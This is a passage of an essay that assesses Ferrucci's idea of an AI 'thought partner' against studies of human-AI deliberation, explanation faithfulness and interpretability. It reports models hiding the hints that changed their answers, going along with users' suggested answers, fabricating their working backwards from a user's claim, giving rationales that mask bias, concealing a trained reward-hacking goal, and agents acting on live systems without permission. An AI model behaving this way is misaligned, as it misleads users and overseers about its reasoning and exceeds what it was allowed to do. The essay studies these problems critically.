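Most of the experiments described so far gave people an explanation to read, whereas Ferrucci wants a dialogue in which the person and the AI question each other. The results are therefore stronger evidence against simply adding explanations to an AI's answers than against a thought partner.

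*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested half of that dialogue. In it, 306 people judged ten loan applications with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Everyone made an initial decision alone and could change it after seeing the advice. Some people could then question the AI about its prediction, including which facts mattered most, what smallest change would reverse it, and what would happen if the applicant's details were different. The last question closely resembles the "what if this were true?" that Ferrucci wants to ask a machine.

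| What people had | Correct decisions | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62% | 57% |
| Dashboard of explanations | 65% | 29% |
| Chat with set questions | 67% | 23% |
| Chat with set questions and extra guidance | 64% | 26% |
| Free chat run by LLM agents | 63% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but the rise in overreliance was. People in the chat with set questions also became better at switching to the AI's answer when it was right, so the good and bad effects largely offset each other. The free chat was the most natural conversation and led people to give up correct answers most often, so being able to question the AI evidently doesn't make people sceptical of it.

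*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested a system closer to Ferrucci's proposal, because it also asked people to defend their views. Participants predicted whether applicants would get into graduate school. They first set a slider for each fact about an applicant, such as grades, to show how much it raised or lowered the chance of admission. The AI then showed its own settings, and each participant discussed with it where they differed. An LLM handled the conversation, while a separate statistical model supplied the predictions and evidence.

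The AI could change its mind too. If U is the AI's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and S is a score for the strength of the person's argument, the system set the AI's new opinion to:

((1 − U) × AI's opinion + S × person's opinion) ÷ (1 − U + S)

Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades lower the chance of admission by 9 points, and the person estimates that they raise it by 3. With U at 0.4 and S at 0.3, the AI moves to −5, a third of the way towards the person. The two can reach this compromise without understanding each other. Of the 48 people who used the system, 15 complained that it relied too heavily on data over logic, and one wasn't sure whether their input had really changed its opinion.

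Even so, people who had the discussion were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for a group that saw a one-way explanation. Overreliance fell from 65% to 47%, while the share of right answers that people rejected stayed about the same. Fifteen people also noticed that the AI favoured American applicants over Asian ones, and one asked why an applicant's country should matter. Ferrucci wants a thought partner to expose hidden assumptions of this kind.

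Of these experiments, this one supports Ferrucci's dialogue most directly, but the evidence has large gaps. The 153 participants judged only four cases each, and those who discussed them with the AI did not do significantly better than people with no AI. The researchers had also chosen hard cases on which the AI was right only half the time, so people lost little by doubting it. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did here, but from an AI that was right 90% of the time, both groups would score about 67% and discussion would have no advantage. This is only a rough guide, because in practice people would probably learn to trust a better AI more.

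Other designs have the AI ask people questions or withhold its recommendation, but there is little evidence on these designs. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested AI-generated questions meant to make users examine the AI's suggestions. It mainly reports how users felt about the questions, including some signs that they lost trust in the AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared five designs with 290 people. One design let people explore the evidence without a recommendation, but this did not make them perform better.

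Ma's participants spent a median of 236 seconds on each decision when they discussed it, compared with 33 when they only read an explanation. They also trusted the AI less when they discussed decisions, which is reasonable when it is wrong half the time but might make such a product hard to sell.

A better partner might save some of that time by knowing what a person needs to discuss. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, also use the term "thought partner". They want a system that understands us, that we can understand, and that shares enough knowledge of the world to give us common ground. This is very close to Ferrucci's shared understanding, but they are more specific about the machine's role, saying it should keep an explicit model of the person's goals, false beliefs, and limited time and attention. Such a partner could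 skip points the person already has right and spend the four minutes on a mistaken belief. Collins and colleagues propose a design philosophy but do not test it on users.

Ferrucci could accept all these results and still say that a judge owes a prisoner reasons, because his argument is about answering for decisions as well as getting them right. Participants in these experiments chose answers, and sometimes argued with a machine about them, but didn't have to justify them to anyone affected. In the loan experiment, researchers asked people which facts mattered most to their decisions and compared the replies with what had driven the AI's predictions. The match was worst among people who had used the free chat, so they would probably have explained the AI's advice to a rejected applicant less accurately than people who had only used the dashboard.

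## How Ferrucci's view compares with interpretability and alignment research

Someone who has to answer for a decision can only pass on the reasons the AI gave. If those reasons had nothing to do with how the AI reached its advice, a parole board could repeat them to a prisoner in good faith and still mislead him. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes what produced the answer, and an explanation can be clear and persuasive without being faithful.

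A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from what it computed, even for a simple sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small LLM made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95, and when asked how, it described the method children learn in school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. Instead, one part of the network had estimated that the sum was near 92, while another had identified the last digit as 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Together these gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

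Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why a model's explanation of its arithmetic can differ from the method it uses. The model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic.

### Three kinds of explanation

People use the word "explanation" for at least three things, and the sum has one of each:

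| Kind of explanation | What it looks like for 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| Stated reasons, which a model writes when someone asks why | "I added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens" |
| Inner computation, which researchers find inside the network | An estimate near 92, combined with a last digit of 5 |
| Derivation, the steps a program follows to get the answer | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |

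The stated reasons and the derivation look almost the same in writing, but a program following the derivation actually carries the 1, and changing that step would change its answer.

Ferrucci prefers derivations, which is why the LLM sandwich has a symbolic reasoning engine in the middle. On the Unqork podcast, he says people in accounting and finance expect "a deterministic explanation" for each decision, meaning one that a fixed process produces the same way every time. An engine can provide that, but its derivation is reliable only if the written rules are sound and the problem is translated into them accurately.

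Suppose a landlord charges $1,400 a month and requires tenants to earn at least three times the rent, or $4,200. An applicant writes that she earns $2,000 every two weeks, which is about $4,333 a month, but the LLM records it as $2,000 a month. The engine reasons correctly from that figure and rejects her. She can find the mistake because the derivation lists her income. If the problem is instead that the rule ignores her large savings, the derivation shows her the rule but doesn't justify it.

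Combining a neural network with symbolic logic doesn't guarantee even this much. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) reviewed 191 studies of such systems and found the gains in explainability "less evident than imagined". They put 74 studies in the least explainable of five categories and 110 in the next. The network often passed its results to the logic in a form that people couldn't read. Elemental Cognition kept its rules readable by writing them in Cogent, its restricted form of English.

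Other researchers have had an LLM translate a question into code and then run the code to get the answer. Young (2026) notes in *Lie to Me* that this makes the explanation faithful by design but doesn't extend to open-ended questions that can't be put into symbols. Many of the decisions Ferrucci worries about most are of this kind, and people who use an LLM for them will mostly have to rely on its stated reasons.

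### Testing stated reasons

Many LLMs now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether it is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably made the difference, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

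Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The least faithful model acknowledged the hints 39.7% of the time and the most faithful 89.9%, so low faithfulness is common but not inevitable. These rates are approximate because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

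One type of hint tested whether models go along with an answer that somebody suggests. When they did, they acknowledged doing so only 53.9% of the time. This is a particular problem for a thought partner, because users share their opinions throughout the conversation. If a doctor mentions that she suspects lupus, the model might repeat her diagnosis with a list of medical reasons, and she might mistake this for an independent second opinion.

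A keyword search also found that models acknowledged hints in their working about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement, though the answers might omit it just because they are short. Either way, users who read only the answer get a less faithful account.

Ferrucci's own case for reasons suggests a different test. He told Ford that reasons are worth having because a listener can apply them to a new problem. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured something very close to this. They took an LLM's answer about one case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and asked a second model to predict what the first would say about a slightly different patient. The second model made one prediction without the first model's explanation and one with it. Their score is the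 share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score would be 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points. Scores across 18 models ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide but left most of the prediction errors uncorrected.

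Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Someone who had seen only the first answer could have defended it in public on a respectable principle and had no sign that the victims' sex mattered.

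Mayne and colleagues think the explanations misled mostly because the models had trouble putting into words how they used the most relevant facts. Hidden bias was not the usual cause. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the person's education or occupation changed, while changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference.

They also found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. They take this as evidence that models have some access to their own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for such access by inserting concepts into a model's internal state, and found that models can report on that state accurately, but not consistently. *Training Language Models to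 Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) explores whether models can be trained to describe their internal mechanisms.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers a more modest interpretation of such training. A model may be better at describing its own internal representations because it already works with them, while another model would first have to translate them. That advantage needn't involve anything like human introspection. A doctor who relies on a model's explanations needs to know how often they are accurate, whether or not the model introspects.

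She can't easily find out. Davies and Bearman (2026) found in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Looking inside the network

Ferrucci wants to build systems that reach their answers through the reasons they give. Interpretability researchers start with a network that already produces answers and try to find out how. They sometimes find steps that a person would recognise.

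Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The team found activity inside the network representing preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question hadn't mentioned. When they suppressed that activity, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct disorders it had also been considering. It had apparently used the symptoms to reach a diagnosis and the diagnosis to choose the next question, much as a doctor would.

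This makes a purely learned system look less like an "alien intelligence". Ferrucci had allowed for that possibility in 2019, when he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that whether a system with human frameworks would look like a neural network was "a bit of a red herring". He thought machine learning could pick up some basic patterns of how the world works from enough examples. He doubted that it would connect those patterns to theories such as gravity unless it also acquired the theories, and he wanted people to help it acquire them.

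The same method also showed Haiku making up its working. The model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, but it couldn't calculate the cosine. The user had suggested that the answer was 4, so Haiku worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and gave 0.8 as the cosine.

These methods are still far from giving a parole board a system it can question. Lindsey's team got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they traced a simplified stand-in for the model before checking the results on the model itself. Anthropic said in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the result, even for prompts of tens of words. For now, tracing a model's inner computation seems more useful to specialists checking whether its stated reasons are generally faithful than to someone making a particular decision.

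### A proof that nobody can explain yet

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude seems to have been something like a thought partner to him, but the proof is opaque to almost everyone else.

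The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there is no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day after the release, the Lean community announced "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

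Ferrucci's standard is that a proof has to convince other mathematicians. This one convinced them within a day, before they understood the argument. Ferrucci had assumed that convincing people meant reasoning in a way they could "understand and replicate". Replicating the check was fairly easy, and a mathematician at MIT compiled the code independently. Understanding the argument will take longer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

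Torres also describes a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person in the ordinary way and posted online the same day. Its readability did not make it more convincing than the other proof, since readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

The Lean proof complicates Ferrucci's preference for derivations. Every step is explicit and anyone can trace it, but the proof has far too many steps to work as an explanation. To help someone understand, a derivation also has to be short enough to follow and use ideas the person knows.

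The proof fits better with Ferrucci's advice from 2026. A learned system proposed ideas and an exact one checked the result, which is roughly how Managed Intelligence divides the work. The proof should reduce doubts about what learned systems can work out, but it supports Ferrucci's view that people shouldn't act on these systems' output without checking it.

People still had to judge whether the statement that Lean checked was the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of four questions the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed for such proofs. The others are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Mathematicians could judge the statement because they agree on what the hypothesis is. Nobody can write a comparable statement of what makes a prison sentence fair, and if someone tried, people would argue more about the statement than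 about the proof.

A mathematician can therefore responsibly rely on the Riemann hypothesis today without following the proof, which is another exception to Ferrucci's rule about answering for decisions.

### Leverage and the electrical grid

Fridman asked Ferrucci in 2019 whether he worried about long-term threats from AI. Ferrucci answered that the danger comes from giving machines too much "leverage", meaning control over things that can hurt us. The machine doesn't have to be intelligent or have bad intentions. For example, hackers could take over a network of driverless cars and cause havoc.

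He counted influence over people as leverage too, because machines can exploit people's fears faster than advertisers and political campaigns do. His main remedy was education. He wanted children to learn how easy it is to trick their brains, which kinds of thinking suit which situations, and how AI can make their reasoning better or worse.

His 2026 advice not to give AI control of the electrical grid follows the same thinking. On the Unqork podcast, he adds that before anyone lets AI act, he wants to know whether the risks are lopsided, whether someone could die and whether a lot of money is at stake.

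This is good advice, and people can follow it without understanding how the AI works. But it isn't enough, as his own worry about persuasion shows. An AI with no access to the grid can still advise the engineer who runs the grid, and the experiments on overreliance suggest the engineer will sometimes accept bad advice. Agents also already act on live systems, sometimes without permission. Davies and Bearman call one such incident, involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of its kind.

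### Sound reasoning for the wrong goal

Withholding control limits the damage a system can do, but alignment researchers also ask whether the system is pursuing the goals people intended. Ferrucci largely assumes that a thought partner would do so, describing it as a friend who serves your values. He came closer to the question when he and Fridman discussed the algorithms that recommend products and posts. He said these algorithms learn to get people to click, and that whether this is good or bad "depends what your goal is."

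An AI can reason soundly toward a bad goal. Suppose an emergency department with one free doctor asks an AI to keep the average wait as short as possible. Two patients arrive together, one with a sprained wrist that takes 10 minutes to treat and one with chest pain that takes 60. If the doctor treats the wrist first, the patients wait 0 and 10 minutes, an average of 5. If the doctor treats the chest pain first, they wait 0 and 60 minutes, an average of 30. The AI therefore recommends treating the wrist first. Its reasoning is valid, faithful and easy to follow, but following the recommendation could kill the patient with chest pain.

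Ferrucci has a good reply to this example. A nurse who asks why the wrist comes first will learn that the AI is minimising the average wait, which treats a minute as equally bad for both patients. Ferrucci wants a thought partner to expose hidden assumptions like this one. The nurse can then reject it and ask for a plan that puts urgent cases first. People often ask for something slightly different from what they want, and asking the AI for its reasons is a good way to find out when they have.

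Ferrucci's approach works only if the goal the AI states is the one it is pursuing. People can read a symbolic engine's written goal, but an LLM's goals come from training, and it may not report them. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score an LLM's answers during training. The researchers had also penalised it for mentioning those biases, so it did not reveal its motive when asked.

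When a user asked this model for the top law schools, it gave a sensible list and then, in 42% of samples, told the user to call 911 if they ever witnessed a crime. It had been trained on text stating that reward models favour such advice in answers about the law. A user could not have learned this by asking more questions about law schools. Lindsey's team found a pattern of activity representing the biases in all 100 of the short conversations they tested. When they suppressed this and related activity, the share of answers mentioning 911 fell to 6%. However, they knew which hidden goal to look for, and someone checking an ordinary model would not.
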